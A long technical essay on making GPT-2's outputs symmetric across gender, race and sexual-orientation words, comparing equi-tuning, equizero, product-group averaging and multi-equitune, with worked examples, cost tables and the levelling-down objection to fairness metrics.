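The result is still equivariant, because each weight depends only on the swapped text and so stays the same whichever version of the text is the input. If all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to equi-tuning. A small neural network can learn the weights from data, but Basu and colleagues used learned weights for images, not for GPT-2.

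The GPT-2 experiments used equizero, the special case in which one version gets all the weight. The software continues both "The gay man was known for" and "The straight man was known for" by five tokens and scores the two texts with the regard classifier. It keeps the continuation with the better score, breaking ties by token probability, and attaches it to both prompts. It repeats these steps until the sentence has 15 tokens. On the translation task, a version of equizero with a different score reached 75 percent without retraining. On the regard test, equizero made the labels more positive as well as more equal.

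Some of that gain comes from choosing between two continuations rather than from symmetry. If 30 percent of continuations were negative for both demographic groups, and the software always kept the better of two independent ones, only 9 percent of its choices would be negative. Drawing both continuations from the same prompt, without swapping any words, would achieve the same reduction. Comparing equizero with this simpler procedure would show what the swap contributes.

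A second problem is that the same classifier chooses the sentences and then evaluates them, which exaggerates the improvement. Suppose 30 percent of the continuations are truly negative, and the classifier detects 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Before selection, it labels 31 percent negative. When the software keeps the better-scoring of two continuations, choosing at random between ties, the classifier labels about 10 percent of the results negative. The true figure also falls, but only to about 15 percent, because the selection favours negative sentences that the classifier misses.

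The texts the classifier scores also include the words "gay" and "straight". If it is biased against texts containing "gay", it will tend to choose the continuation written for the straight man even when the other is just as favourable. The regard gap would not reveal this, because the final sentences are still the same for both men. Masking the two words before scoring would prevent this bias.

Basu and colleagues describe equizero's text as high in quality, but some of their printed samples hardly make sense. In one, which the classifier rated positive, a straight man was well known for "playing it fast at heart". A program that scores five-token fragments may reward pleasant words more than pleasant meanings. The follow-up paper came without code for equizero's language version, so Vlasenko and colleagues tested only the earlier method.

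### The levelling-down debate

Suppose that 20 percent of a model's sentences about straight men are negative, and 40 percent of those about gay men. There are many ways to close the gap:

| Outcome | Straight men | Gay men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Both at the worse level | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Both halfway | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Both at the better level | 20% | 20% | 0 |

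A measure that records only the gap can't distinguish the last three rows. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticize the field for relying on such measures. They use "levelling down" to mean making a better-off group worse off without helping the worse-off group.

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. The designers first flag more Black patients whose results are uncertain, which causes some unnecessary check-ups but catches more cancers. If a gap remains, they can close it by no longer flagging some White patients whose results are uncertain. This is levelling down, because more White patients then have undetected cancer and no Black patient is better off.

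Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why software so often takes the second step. It is designed to equalize rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, and changing uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy less than bringing the worse-off group all the way up. They ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found that both narrowed gaps partly by worsening the better-off group's results. Equi-tuning averages outputs for a similar reason. Basu and colleagues looked for the equivariant model closest to the original, and the point closest to two different outputs is their midpoint.

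The philosophical background is the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, which Derek Parfit and Larry Temkin have discussed at length. If only equality mattered, blinding the sighted would improve a world in which some people are blind. Most egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several. Prioritarians hold that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, while sufficientarians hold that everyone should have enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers who measure only gaps between groups adopt the strictest form of egalitarianism by default, usually without considering the alternatives.

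The objection applies to GPT-2, but less strongly than in medicine. The harm to straight men in the halfway outcome is unnecessary, since the model could use its output for "The straight man" after both prompts. But an unflattering sentence about an unnamed straight man harms hardly anyone, whereas a missed cancer seriously harms a particular patient. The same sentence about a gay man may reinforce a prejudice that already affects people's lives. More favourable text is also not always better, since a model that could only write praise would be useless for fiction or news.

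Bringing everyone up to the better level also has problems. Somebody has to decide which output is better for each prompt, and neither gender can be the standard throughout because GPT-2's gender bias runs in opposite directions after the respect and occupation prompts. If GPT-2 described gay men exactly as it describes straight men, it would also lose whatever is true and specific in its text about gay people. Averaging keeps some of this specific content, but also applies it to straight men.

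As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set an acceptable level for each group instead of requiring equal levels. Himmelreich and colleagues defend a similar standard, that everyone be treated well enough. If the model in the table were allowed at most 35 percent negative sentences about any demographic group, the original model would fail for gay men, and the halfway outcome would pass for both groups. With a limit of 25 percent, the original would still fail only for gay men, but the halfway outcome would fail for both groups. Whether averaging helps by this standard depends on the limit chosen.

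Equivariance and a minimum standard are compatible, so a developer could require both. Reporting only the difference between two demographic groups leaves out the information needed to check the minimum standard. The bar charts in Basu and colleagues' papers show the level for each demographic group, so they could see that the negativity had moved. Their experiments changed one axis at a time, while Baltaji and colleagues applied the method to several axes at once through product groups.

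## Extending the symmetry to combinations of axes

Basu and colleagues altered GPT-2 separately for gender, race and sexual orientation, and left combinations of axes to future work. Baltaji and colleagues combine the swaps into one symmetry group, so a single model covers all three axes and their intersections. The averaging formula stays the same but runs over every combination of swaps, which takes more forward passes.

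### The product group

Let g be the gender swap, which exchanges "man" and "woman", and let r be the race swap, which exchanges "Black" and "White". The product group of the two axes has four operations:

| Operation | "The Black woman worked as" becomes |
|---|---|
| e (no change) | The Black woman worked as |
| g | The Black man worked as |
| r | The White woman worked as |
| gr (both swaps) | The White man worked as |

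These operations can turn any of the four descriptions into any of the other three. Equivariance ties two prompts together only if some operation turns one into the other. The gender swap changes only the person's gender and the race swap only their race, so neither swap alone would tie all four descriptions together.

The order of the swaps doesn't matter, because the two word lists have no words in common. Baltaji and colleagues state their method for semidirect products, a wider class in which order can matter, but point out that separate lists reduce this to the simple case. Order would matter if the lists overlapped. For example, if the gender list included the pair "lesbian" and "gay" and the sexual orientation list included "gay" and "straight", swapping gender first would turn "lesbian" into "straight", but swapping orientation first would turn it into "gay". Combining the two swaps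 repeatedly could rearrange the three words in all six possible ways, so the group would have more than four operations.

### More axes and more categories

A third swap, s, exchanges "gay" and "straight". The product group then has eight operations: e, g, r, s, gr, gs, rs and grs. Applied to "the gay Black woman", grs gives "the straight White man", e leaves the phrase unchanged, and the other six operations give the remaining six intersections. Exact averaging takes eight forward passes per token, or 120 for a continuation of 15 tokens.

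Some of these passes are redundant. The race and orientation swaps don't change "The woman worked as", so the eight versions of this prompt include only two different texts, and the software could run GPT-2 once on each. It would need more runs as soon as the model generated a word that those swaps change, such as "Black" or "gay".

For an axis with more than two categories, the cyclic shift described earlier is enough. Kirk and colleagues compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. Shifting this list by one, two or three places turns any of the four words into any other, so the group needs only four operations, including no shift, instead of the 24 possible reorderings. Adding gender brings the total to 8 operations instead of 48. The difference is much larger for the attributes behind Himmelreich and colleagues' 2,592 intersections, which would need 2,592 operations with cyclic shifts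 but more than eight quadrillion with all reorderings.

If the prompt describes one person, averaging over all reorderings would give the same result for neutral words as averaging over cyclic shifts, because each category would still appear equally often. The results can differ for the listed words themselves. With the list Black, White, Asian, the cyclic shift makes "White" as likely after "The Black man" as "Asian" is after "The White man". But "White" and "Asian" can still have different probabilities after "The Black man", whereas averaging over all six orders would make them equal. The results can also differ for prompts that mention people of different races, as they can with a single axis.

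### A worked example

Suppose that a hostile neutral word has a probability of 0.10 after a prompt about a Black woman, and 0.02 after the same prompt about a Black man, a White woman or a White man. The table shows how each kind of averaging changes these probabilities.

| Prompt about a | GPT-2 | Gender average only | Race average only | Product average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
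| White woman | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Black man | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Black woman | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Gender averaging makes the hostile word equally likely for men and women of the same race, but leaves it three times as likely for Black people as for White people. It also triples the probability for Black men, which in GPT-2 was no higher than for White people. Race averaging likewise triples the probability for White women. Each average therefore moves half of the extra probability from Black women to one other intersectional group and leaves the other two groups unchanged.

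Averaging the outputs of the two single-axis models would not solve the problem. The probabilities would be 0.02 for White men, 0.04 for White women and Black men, and 0.06 for Black women. The average has neither symmetry, because the probabilities differ between men and women of the same race and between Black and White people of the same gender.

The product average is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.04 for all four groups. Black women's figure falls by 60 percent and the other three double, so the levelling-down objection applies here too. With three axes and only one of the eight intersections at 0.10, the common value would be 0.03, because the excess is spread over more groups. If the software averages logits, as the earlier code did, the common value in the four-way example is also about 0.03 before rescaling, since a geometric mean gives less weight to a single high value.

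### When single-axis symmetry is enough

Baltaji and colleagues write that reducing bias between men and women, and between Black and White people, "does not guarantee fairness for demographics at the intersection". This holds when fairness is measured by averages, because good and bad treatment can cancel out, and when each axis has a separate model, as the worked example shows. It does not hold for a single model that is exactly equivariant to both swaps on every input.

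The reason is a short derivation from the definition of equivariance, not a finding of Baltaji and colleagues. If f is such a model and x is any prompt, then

f(grx) = g f(rx) = gr f(x)

The first step applies the gender symmetry to the prompt rx, whose race words are already swapped. The second applies the race symmetry to x. The model is therefore also equivariant to gr, and so to the whole product group. Gender symmetry makes the probability of the hostile word equal for Black women and Black men, and race symmetry makes it equal for Black men and White men. It must then be equal for Black women and White men, so the model can't give the word a higher probability for Black women alone.

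The words "on every input" are essential because the derivation requires the gender symmetry to hold for prompts that also mention race, and the race symmetry to hold for prompts that also mention gender.

Mathematicians use the same argument to avoid checking every operation in a large group. A generating set is a set of operations that combine to produce all the others, as g and r do here. *Theory for Equivariant Quantum Neural Networks* (2022) states that a linear map is equivariant to a finite group exactly when it is equivariant to a generating set, and that a generating set needs at most log₂|G| operations. The derivation above doesn't assume linearity, so it also applies to GPT-2, which is not linear. *A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups* (Finzi, Welling and Wilson, 2021) uses generators in the same way to design equivariant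 networks. To audit a model for exact symmetry on three axes, one could therefore test three swaps instead of seven, provided that the test prompts include the combined descriptions.

The argument also works when the symmetry is only approximate. Suppose that on every prompt, including combined ones, each swap changes the probability of a neutral word by a factor of at most 1.1. Changing "Black woman" to "White man" takes two swaps, so it changes the word's probability by a factor of at most 1.1², or 1.21. With three axes the limit is 1.1³, or about 1.33. Molina and Loiseau needed independence conditions to combine the unfairness on each axis in this way, because they measured each axis by averaging over the others.

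Requiring equivariance to the product group is therefore no stricter than requiring one model to have both single-axis symmetries. The product group is useful in practice because it provides a way to build such a model. Baltaji and colleagues similarly describe their step as a move from separate groups for each pair of categories to "one single product group".

### Averaging one axis at a time

Another way to get a model with both symmetries is to average over race first and then apply gender averaging to the result. The race-averaged model is

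f(x) = ½ [ M(x) + r⁻¹M(rx) ]

and averaging it over gender gives

½ [ f(x) + g⁻¹f(gx) ] = ¼ [ M(x) + r⁻¹M(rx) + g⁻¹M(gx) + g⁻¹r⁻¹M(rgx) ]

This is the equi-tuning formula for the product group. In the worked example, averaging over race gives 0.02 for men and 0.06 for women, and averaging over gender then gives 0.04 for both. Starting with gender gives the same result. The second average does not undo the first because the swaps can be applied in either order, but it could when the lists overlap, as they do in the "lesbian" example.

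Averaging in two stages doesn't save any forward passes, because GPT-2 still has to run on each of the four different inputs in the last formula. *Enabling computation of correlation bounds for finite-dimensional quantum systems via symmetrisation* (2018) uses the same rearrangement into nested averages to speed up a calculation in quantum physics. There the symmetries rearrange a matrix that the computer has already calculated, so each stage can reuse the result of the previous one. Word swaps change GPT-2's input, so what the model would have written about a White man can't be worked out from earlier results. Baltaji and colleagues' multi-equitune method avoids some of these runs by changing the construction.

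The two-stage calculation also shows how far the product average moves the model from GPT-2. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (Zhou, Foit and colleagues, 2026) describes group averaging as a projection, which replaces a model with the nearest one that has the symmetry and leaves it unchanged if it already has the symmetry. In the worked example, gender averaging moves two of the four probabilities by 0.04 each, a squared distance of 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032. Race averaging then moves all four by 0.02, adding 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016. As in Pythagoras' theorem, the total of 0.0048 equals the squared distance from GPT-2 to the product average. Enforcing exact symmetry on a second axis therefore never brings the model closer to GPT-2, and usually moves it further away.

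Changing a model by averaging can make it more accurate. Zhou and colleagues explain that averaging never increases the expected squared error if both the correct answers and the data have the symmetry. When they tested it on models that simulate physical systems, accuracy improved in many cases, but not for one set of fluid simulations whose starting conditions broke the symmetry. Human writing also breaks the symmetry between demographic words, since people write different things, and different amounts, about Black women and White men. So there is no mathematical reason to expect the product average to predict real text better than GPT-2 does, and fairness has to be the reason for using it.

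### The exact guarantee

Product equi-tuning extends the single-axis fairness condition to every operation h in the product group, so that for every prompt x and every continuation y,

P(hy | hx) = P(y | x)

If swapping listed words turns one prompt into another, the same swap turns each continuation of the first prompt into an equally probable continuation of the second. For example, "being honest" is equally likely after "The gay Black woman was known for" and after the same prompt about any of the other seven intersections. This also holds for prompts that nobody has tested.

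After a prompt that contains none of the listed words, such as "The doctor was a", the model must give "Black woman", "Black man", "White woman" and "White man" equal probabilities.

Baltaji and colleagues focus on the strict version of equi-tuning. They write that their methods extend easily to the relaxed version, but the relaxed version's guarantee is as limited for combinations of axes as it is for a single axis. The strict version still has its problem with "his" and "her", because the product group contains the same gender swap.

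The guarantee covers simple descriptions as well as combined ones, since the product group includes each single-axis swap. With two categories on each of three axes, the 26 descriptions that mention one or more axes fall into seven sets, according to which axes they mention. For example, "the man" and "the woman" form one set, and the four combinations of race and gender form another. The model treats all the descriptions within a set alike, but the guarantee doesn't cover differences between sets, because no swap adds or removes a word.

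## Reducing the cost from a product to a sum

Exact averaging over the product group takes eight forward passes per token for three axes with two categories each, and 1,024 for ten such axes. Baltaji and colleagues propose multi-equitune, in which the number of passes grows with the sum of the group sizes instead of their product. Its output is still exactly equivariant, so it treats all intersections alike. But it saves passes by running GPT-2 on only a few of the swapped prompts, and the choice of those prompts affects what the model writes about everyone.

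### How multi-equitune works

The method needs a reference category on each axis. Suppose these are "man", "White" and "straight", and the prompt is "The gay Black woman was known for". Multi-equitune calculates one list of next-token probabilities for each axis and then averages the lists. For the gender list, the software takes three steps:

1. It replaces the words on the other axes with their reference categories, which gives "The straight White woman was known for".
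2. It applies equi-tuning for gender alone, which means running GPT-2 on this text and on "The straight White man was known for".
3. It symmetrises the result over the other axes, which means giving "Black" and "White" the average of their two probabilities, and doing the same for "gay" and "straight".

The last step is necessary because GPT-2 ran only on prompts about straight White people. Without it, the probabilities of "White" and "Black" would reflect the reference category instead of the person in the prompt. The race and orientation lists work the same way:

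| List | Text after step 1 | GPT-2 runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | the straight White woman | the straight White woman, the straight White man |
| Race | the straight Black man | the straight Black man, the straight White man |
| Orientation | the gay White man | the gay White man, the straight White man |

For two axes, the formula is as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

M_G(x) = Sym₁[ M₂( Inv₁(x) ) ] + Sym₂[ M₁( Inv₂(x) ) ]

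Inv₁ puts the reference category on axis 1, M₂ is the model after equi-tuning on axis 2, and Sym₁ averages the output over the swaps on axis 1. For N axes, with −i standing for every axis except i, it becomes

M_G(x) = Σᵢ Sym₋ᵢ[ Mᵢ( Inv₋ᵢ(x) ) ]

The N lists of probabilities add up to N instead of 1, so for GPT-2 the software averages them instead of summing.

For images, Inv can be an average of all rotated copies of a picture. No word is halfway between "man" and "woman", so someone has to choose a reference for text.

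The replacement also needs care when a text mentions several people. Baltaji and colleagues define it as always being a swapped version of the whole text. Turning every gender word into "man" instead would change "The man hired the woman" to "The man hired the man". One suitable rule is to swap the words, if necessary, so that the first gender word is "man". "The woman hired the man" then becomes "The man hired the woman", and the choice of whether to swap stays the same as the text grows.

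### Why the output is still equivariant

The proof takes one list at a time. Let g be the gender swap, r the race swap, and T(x) the gender list for a prompt x.

Swapping the gender words in the prompt doesn't affect step 1, which alters only race words. Equi-tuning for gender then makes the same swap in the output, changing it from y to gy. In step 3 the software averages gy with its race-swapped copy, rgy. The order of the two swaps doesn't matter (they commute), so rgy equals gry, and the average is g applied to the average of y and ry. Therefore T(gx) = gT(x).

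If the prompt's race changes, step 1 removes the change, so T(rx) = T(x). Step 3 makes "Black" and "White" equally likely, so swapping them has no effect and rT(x) = T(x). Therefore, T(rx) = rT(x).

The gender list therefore has both symmetries. The race list does too, by the same argument with gender and race exchanged, and an average of equivariant lists is equivariant. The argument fails if the swaps don't commute on the output, as with the overlapping word lists for "lesbian" and "gay". Baltaji and colleagues state commutativity as an assumption, and the separate lists they use for GPT-2 satisfy it.

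### Counting forward passes

Each list needs as many passes as its axis has categories, so the total is the sum over the axes.

| Axes | Exact averaging | Multi-equitune | Different texts in multi-equitune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 2 categories | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Three with 2 categories | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ten with 2 categories | 1,024 | 20 | 11 |
| Four with 3, 6, 4 and 7 categories | 504 | 20 | 17 |
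| The attributes behind Himmelreich and colleagues' 2,592 intersections | 2,592 | 30 | 25 |

The numbers in the last column are smaller because the text with the reference category on every axis occurs in every list. The software could run GPT-2 on that text once and reuse the output, which would reduce the computation for three axes to half that of exact averaging. Baltaji and colleagues don't count this reduction.

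In the introduction to the published version, Baltaji and colleagues give the cost as N times the sum, where N is the number of axes, but elsewhere they give the plain sum. With the extra factor, three axes would take 18 passes, more than twice as many as exact averaging. The formula supports the plain sum, because each of the N lists requires passes only for its own axis.

The saving is modest for the three axes in the GPT-2 experiments, where a 15-token continuation takes 90 passes instead of 120. Baltaji and colleagues write that they wanted to confirm that the saving grows with group size, not to handle extremely large groups. Their largest test, on images, used a product group with 210 operations, for which multi-equitune needs 17 passes.

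They measured memory on GPT-2 with the three axes, processing one prompt at a time:

| Model | Memory |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,875 MiB |
| Exact averaging | 2,753 MiB |
| Multi-equitune | 2,345 MiB |

Multi-equitune uses 15 percent less memory in total than exact averaging. It adds 470 MiB to the original model's memory use, while exact averaging adds 878 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a million bytes). Memory use grows more slowly than the number of passes because all the passes share one copy of the model's parameters. On an image model with four rotations and two flips, where exact averaging again takes eight passes and multi-equitune six, multi-equitune used between 7 and 15 percent less memory.

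### Dependence on the reference category

The savings come at a price that follows from the formula, although Baltaji and colleagues don't work it out. GPT-2 runs only on prompts that differ from the reference on at most one axis. With k two-way axes, and a prompt that names a category on each of them, the probability of a neutral word w is

P(w) = ½ P(w | reference) + (1/2k) × Σ P(w | reference with one axis changed)

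The reference text has half the total weight, however many axes there are. The k texts that differ from it on one axis share the other half, and the remaining intersections have no weight.

In the earlier example, a hostile word had a probability of 0.10 after a prompt about a Black woman and 0.02 for the other three intersections. Exact averaging gives 0.04 for everyone. With multi-equitune, the result depends on the reference:

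| Reference | Gender list | Race list | Result for all four intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| White woman | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Black man | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Black woman | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In every row, the model treats the four intersections equally, so a test that compares them would find no difference. But the hostile word is three times as common in the last row as in the first.

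With "White man" as the reference, GPT-2 never runs on "The Black woman", even when that is the original prompt. This helps here because it removes the extra hostility without making anyone's text worse. But it also removes anything favourable or true that GPT-2 associates only with Black women. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) prove more generally in *Test-Time Symmetrization* that sampling from one version of a prompt, however many times, cannot show what the model would do with the other versions.

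With "straight White man" as the reference, multi-equitune runs GPT-2 on texts about straight White men and three groups that differ from them in exactly one respect: straight White women, straight Black men and gay White men. It therefore estimates the effects of gender and race from texts about White women and Black men, the same two groups that the courts in Crenshaw's article had in mind. It avoids the courts' result because it applies the same output to everybody, but texts about Black women contribute nothing to that output.

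The reference also affects prompts that mention a single axis. After "The woman worked as a", the race and orientation lists both come from GPT-2's output for "The man worked as a", because step 1 replaces the gender word. Only the gender list uses the output for "The woman", with half the weight. In a three-axis model with "man" as the reference, the output for "The man" therefore gets five sixths of the weight in each neutral word's probability. In the earlier table, GPT-2 gave "doctor" 0.30 and "nurse" 0.10 after "man", and the reverse after "woman". Exact averaging gives both words 0.20. Multi-equitune gives "doctor" 0.27 and "nurse" 0.13 if the reference is "man", and the reverse if it is "woman".

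This should show up in the regard test. GPT-2 wrote more negatively about men after the respect prompts and about women after the occupation prompts. Using "man" as the reference would probably make the respect sentences more negative for everyone than exact averaging would, and the occupation sentences less negative. The paper by Baltaji and colleagues doesn't name the reference categories behind its GPT-2 results, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for them in the released code. Running the test with two opposite references, such as "straight White man" and "gay Black woman", would show how much the choice affects the results.

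On average, choosing a new reference at random for each token would remove the dependence. The four results in the table average 0.04, which matches the result of exact averaging, and the two match for neutral words in general.

### Weaker pronoun agreement

A second problem affects words on the swap lists, and a random reference would not solve it. In the race and orientation lists, step 3 makes "he" and "she" equally likely whatever the prompt. Only the gender list differs between "The man said that" and "The woman said that", and with three axes it makes up a third of the average.

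Suppose GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 0.50 and "she" 0.10 after a prompt about a man, and swaps these values after a prompt about a woman, regardless of race and orientation. Exact averaging keeps these values. In multi-equitune, the gender list also has 0.50 and 0.10, but the other lists each have 0.30 for both words. With three axes, "he" gets (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.30)/3 ≈ 0.37 and "she" gets (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30)/3 ≈ 0.23.

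| Method | "He" after "man" | "She" after "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averaging | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Multi-equitune, two axes | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Multi-equitune, three axes | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Multi-equitune, ten axes | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With three axes, 39 percent of these pronouns after "man" would be "she", compared with 17 percent under exact averaging. The output is still equivariant, because the percentages for "he" and "she" are reversed after "woman". Averaging logits instead of probabilities is only slightly better, since the odds of "he" against "she" still fall from 5:1 to about 1.7:1.

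In general, the difference between the two pronouns shrinks by a factor of k. The same applies to "Black" and "White" or "gay" and "straight", so a text about a Black woman becomes more likely to refer to her as White later on. Both these errors and the computing time that multi-equitune saves grow with the number of axes.

The relaxed version of equi-tuning could exempt the pronouns, but it needs GPT-2's output for the original prompt. With "White man" as the reference, a prompt about a Black woman would take one extra pass through GPT-2. The guarantee would also no longer cover whole sentences.

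### Is the loss negligible?

Baltaji and colleagues acknowledge that multi-equitune can represent fewer equivariant functions than exact averaging. Unlike multi-equitune, equi-tuning is a universal approximator, meaning that with a flexible enough underlying model it can approximate any continuous equivariant function as closely as desired. If the underlying model were linear, running it on an average of inputs would be the same as averaging its outputs, and the two methods would agree exactly for outputs that should not change under the swaps. They differ because GPT-2 is not linear.

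They argue that the loss is negligible when the underlying model is large and pretrained. To support this, they tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with descriptions, on two sets of images that they had rotated and flipped. Without further training, multi-equitune classified the images about as well as exact averaging across four versions of CLIP. Equizero, which picks the best output instead of averaging, also did about as well with the construction that needs less computation as with the full group.

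This is good evidence for images but weak evidence for GPT-2. A photograph of a dog shows the same dog after rotation, so CLIP can find the right answer from a single well-chosen orientation. GPT-2's output for "The White man" can't replace its output for "The Black woman", because the method is meant to address the difference between them. Exact averaging is also a weak baseline for part of the test, because Basu, Katdare and colleagues found that it performs poorly on tasks when the model gets no further training.

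Baltaji and colleagues measured accuracy in one of their language comparisons. They added "turn up" and "turn down" to the task of translating commands into actions, so that the hardest test set needs three symmetries at once and a product group of eight elements. Multi-equitune again came close to exact averaging. But the models were small networks, and the researchers trained them for another 10,000 steps after adding the symmetry, which they did not do with GPT-2. Such training can make up for the weaker agreement, for example by making the one list that distinguishes "left" from "right" more extreme.

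GPT-2's perplexity was only slightly worse with multi-equitune than with exact averaging. This suggests the damage to ordinary text is small, but comparing how often each version gets a pronoun wrong after a prompt about a man or a woman would check this directly.

### Exact symmetry in one pass

If the software will replace demographic words with reference categories anyway, one forward pass is enough. It could run GPT-2 on "The straight White man was known for" and then swap the listed words in the output to match the original prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention an axis, the software averages the output over that axis's swaps, which takes no further passes. This method is exactly equivariant, and "he" keeps its probability of 0.50 after a prompt about a man.

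Baltaji and colleagues object that canonicalization, the general technique, needs an auxiliary network to find the standard version of an input. That is true of photographs, where the network has to work out which way is up, but in a prompt the word "woman" already gives the category. They also object that canonicalization performs worse than some alternatives without further training. For GPT-2, the main drawback is that everybody would get text written about straight White men. Multi-equitune with the same reference reduces that share to half, but it requires the extra passes and gives weaker agreement.

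A random swap removes the dependence on a reference at the same price. The software draws one swap at random, lets the model write its whole answer to the swapped prompt and undoes the swap in the answer. For a prompt x and a continuation y, the probability is

P_G(y | x) = (1/|G|) × Σ P(hy | hx)

where the sum runs over every operation h in the group. Swapping words in both x and y only reorders the terms, so the total stays the same. The output therefore meets the definition of equivariance for randomly drawn answers in *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026): once the software has undone the swap, each answer has the same probability whichever version of the prompt the model received. For the prompt about a gay Black woman, GPT-2 would write about each of the eight intersections one time in eight, and the software would change the words back.

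If the software instead draws a new swap for every token, the result is exact equi-tuning, because drawing a token from an average of eight lists is the same as choosing one list at random and drawing from it. Generating randomly drawn text therefore doesn't require eight passes per token, or six. The full average is still needed to calculate perplexity, to always choose the most likely token, and to average logits.

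Drawing one swap for the whole text also has the advantage that all parts of a sentence come from the same run. Token-by-token averaging can mix two harmless descriptions into a hostile one, as in the earlier "tough and cruel" example. With a single swap, every sentence is one that GPT-2 would have written about somebody. "His" and "her" remain a problem because they are not on the swap lists, but a grammar program could usually work out from the finished sentence whether "her" should become "his" or "him". The guarantee would then depend on the program's accuracy.

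A random swap equalizes the output across groups but doesn't improve it. If GPT-2 writes something vicious about gay Black women a tenth of the time, then after the swap every group gets that text in one answer out of 80.

### Averaging over a sample of swaps

Instead of using one swap or all of them, a method can average over a random sample. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, an earlier paper by Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), proves that exact symmetry by averaging can require all |G| operations, while approximate symmetry needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of |G|. The first result doesn't apply to multi-equitune because the swaps that turn a prompt into the reference depend on the prompt, so it doesn't average over a fixed set.

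Tahmasebi and Weber apply the second result to language models. Let m be the number of random swaps, and measure the error as a fraction of the original variation between the swapped versions. With probability at least 1 − δ, one random set of swaps keeps the error within the following limit for every model at once:

error ≤ (8/3) × √( ln(|G|/δ) / m )

This limit is not useful for small groups. With δ = 0.05 and three two-way axes, it requires 145 swaps to get the error below one half, while averaging over all eight operations would remove the error completely. For ten axes, it requires 283 swaps instead of 1,024. In practice the errors were much smaller, at about 1/√m for m swaps. Twenty swaps, which take as much computation as multi-equitune for ten axes, would then leave 22 percent of the variation. If a word's probability originally varied between intersections with a standard deviation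 of 0.01, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.0022.

A bad choice of swaps can leave a bias in place. In the four-way example, averaging only over "no change" and "swap both gender and race" gives the hostile word a probability of 0.06 for Black women and White men, and 0.02 for Black men and White women. Two-way axes are the hardest case. Tahmasebi and Weber use the group formed by these axes to show that the logarithm is unavoidable, since averaging over fewer than k swaps always leaves some pattern of differences across k axes unchanged.

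The limit applies to an average over all versions of a prompt, not to each version, as Tahmasebi and Weber point out. This is a more serious problem for fairness. With 1,024 intersections, a typical deviation of 0.0022 could mean a deviation of 0.07 for one intersection and none for the rest. Intersectional tests are supposed to detect cases like this, where the average looks good but one small group fares badly. Multi-equitune rules them out because its equality is exact for every prompt.

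### Use on current models

On a current chat assistant, extra passes take far more compute than on GPT-2, because the models are larger and their answers longer. A 1,000-token answer would take 8,000 passes with exact averaging over three axes and 6,000 with multi-equitune. These systems also save intermediate results for the text so far, and each swapped copy needs its own set, so the extra memory grows with the length of the conversation.

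Access is another obstacle, because both averaging methods need the probability of every possible next token. Companies that offer a model only through an online service usually return text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Developers can apply the methods to their own models, and anyone can apply them to open ones, but outside researchers mostly can't use them on the leading commercial systems.

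A single random swap needs only the finished text, so it would work with these systems too. It can also handle words that are made up of several tokens, which are awkward for methods that exchange the probabilities of single tokens.

If a question has a short answer, the software can give the model several versions of it and take a vote. Tahmasebi and Weber tested this on four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to work out who was tallest from comparisons between 11 people. The rewritings changed the order of the statements and replaced "taller than" with "shorter than", switching the names to keep the meaning. The model was right 51 percent of the time with a single answer, 79 percent with a vote over 16 answers to the original question, and 99 percent with a vote over 16 rewritings. A similar vote could decide whether a model recommends a job applicant,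 with the gender and race words changed each time. Voting would not work for an essay or a reference letter, because there is no obvious way to combine 16 of them.

Voting doesn't remove a bias that all the versions share. When asked whether a small graph contained a loop, the models tended to answer yes even when it didn't, however the graph was written. Single answers were wrong in this way for 48 percent of the graphs without loops, compared with 62 percent for the vote over rewritten versions. Similarly, if a model underrated every applicant from an unfashionable university, voting over versions with different genders and races would not help.

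Developers can also do the extra computation once, during training. Hong and colleagues trained models on equivalent versions of the same puzzles, together with partly solved puzzles that the models had to complete. The share of problems that an 8-billion-parameter model solved in every version rose from 47.7 to 86.1 percent. In a smaller model, adding the equivalent versions raised average success by 1.4 points with one kind of partly solved puzzle but lowered it by one point with another. Such training doesn't change the number of passes per token, but the symmetry is only approximate, so someone still has to test the intersections.

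A new model could have the symmetry built in from the start. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* describes a single network that can follow different symmetry groups, depending on an extra input. The method starts with a network that is equivariant to every reordering of its inputs. GPT-2 and today's chat assistants are not, so the method is not a way to repair an existing language model.

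## What the tests show and how other methods compare

Baltaji and colleagues ran the regard test on GPT-2 and on two altered versions, one with exact averaging over the eight combined swaps and one with multi-equitune. The gaps between demographic groups shrank in both altered versions. This was almost certain in advance, because both constructions guarantee equal treatment for the listed words. The perplexity scores are more informative, and so would be several tests that the paper does not include.

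### The three-axis experiment

Each altered model covers gender, race and sexual orientation together, whereas the earlier experiments needed a separate model for each axis. The prompts used the usual respect and occupation openings with descriptions such as "man" or "Black man". Each bar in the charts again represents 500 sentences.

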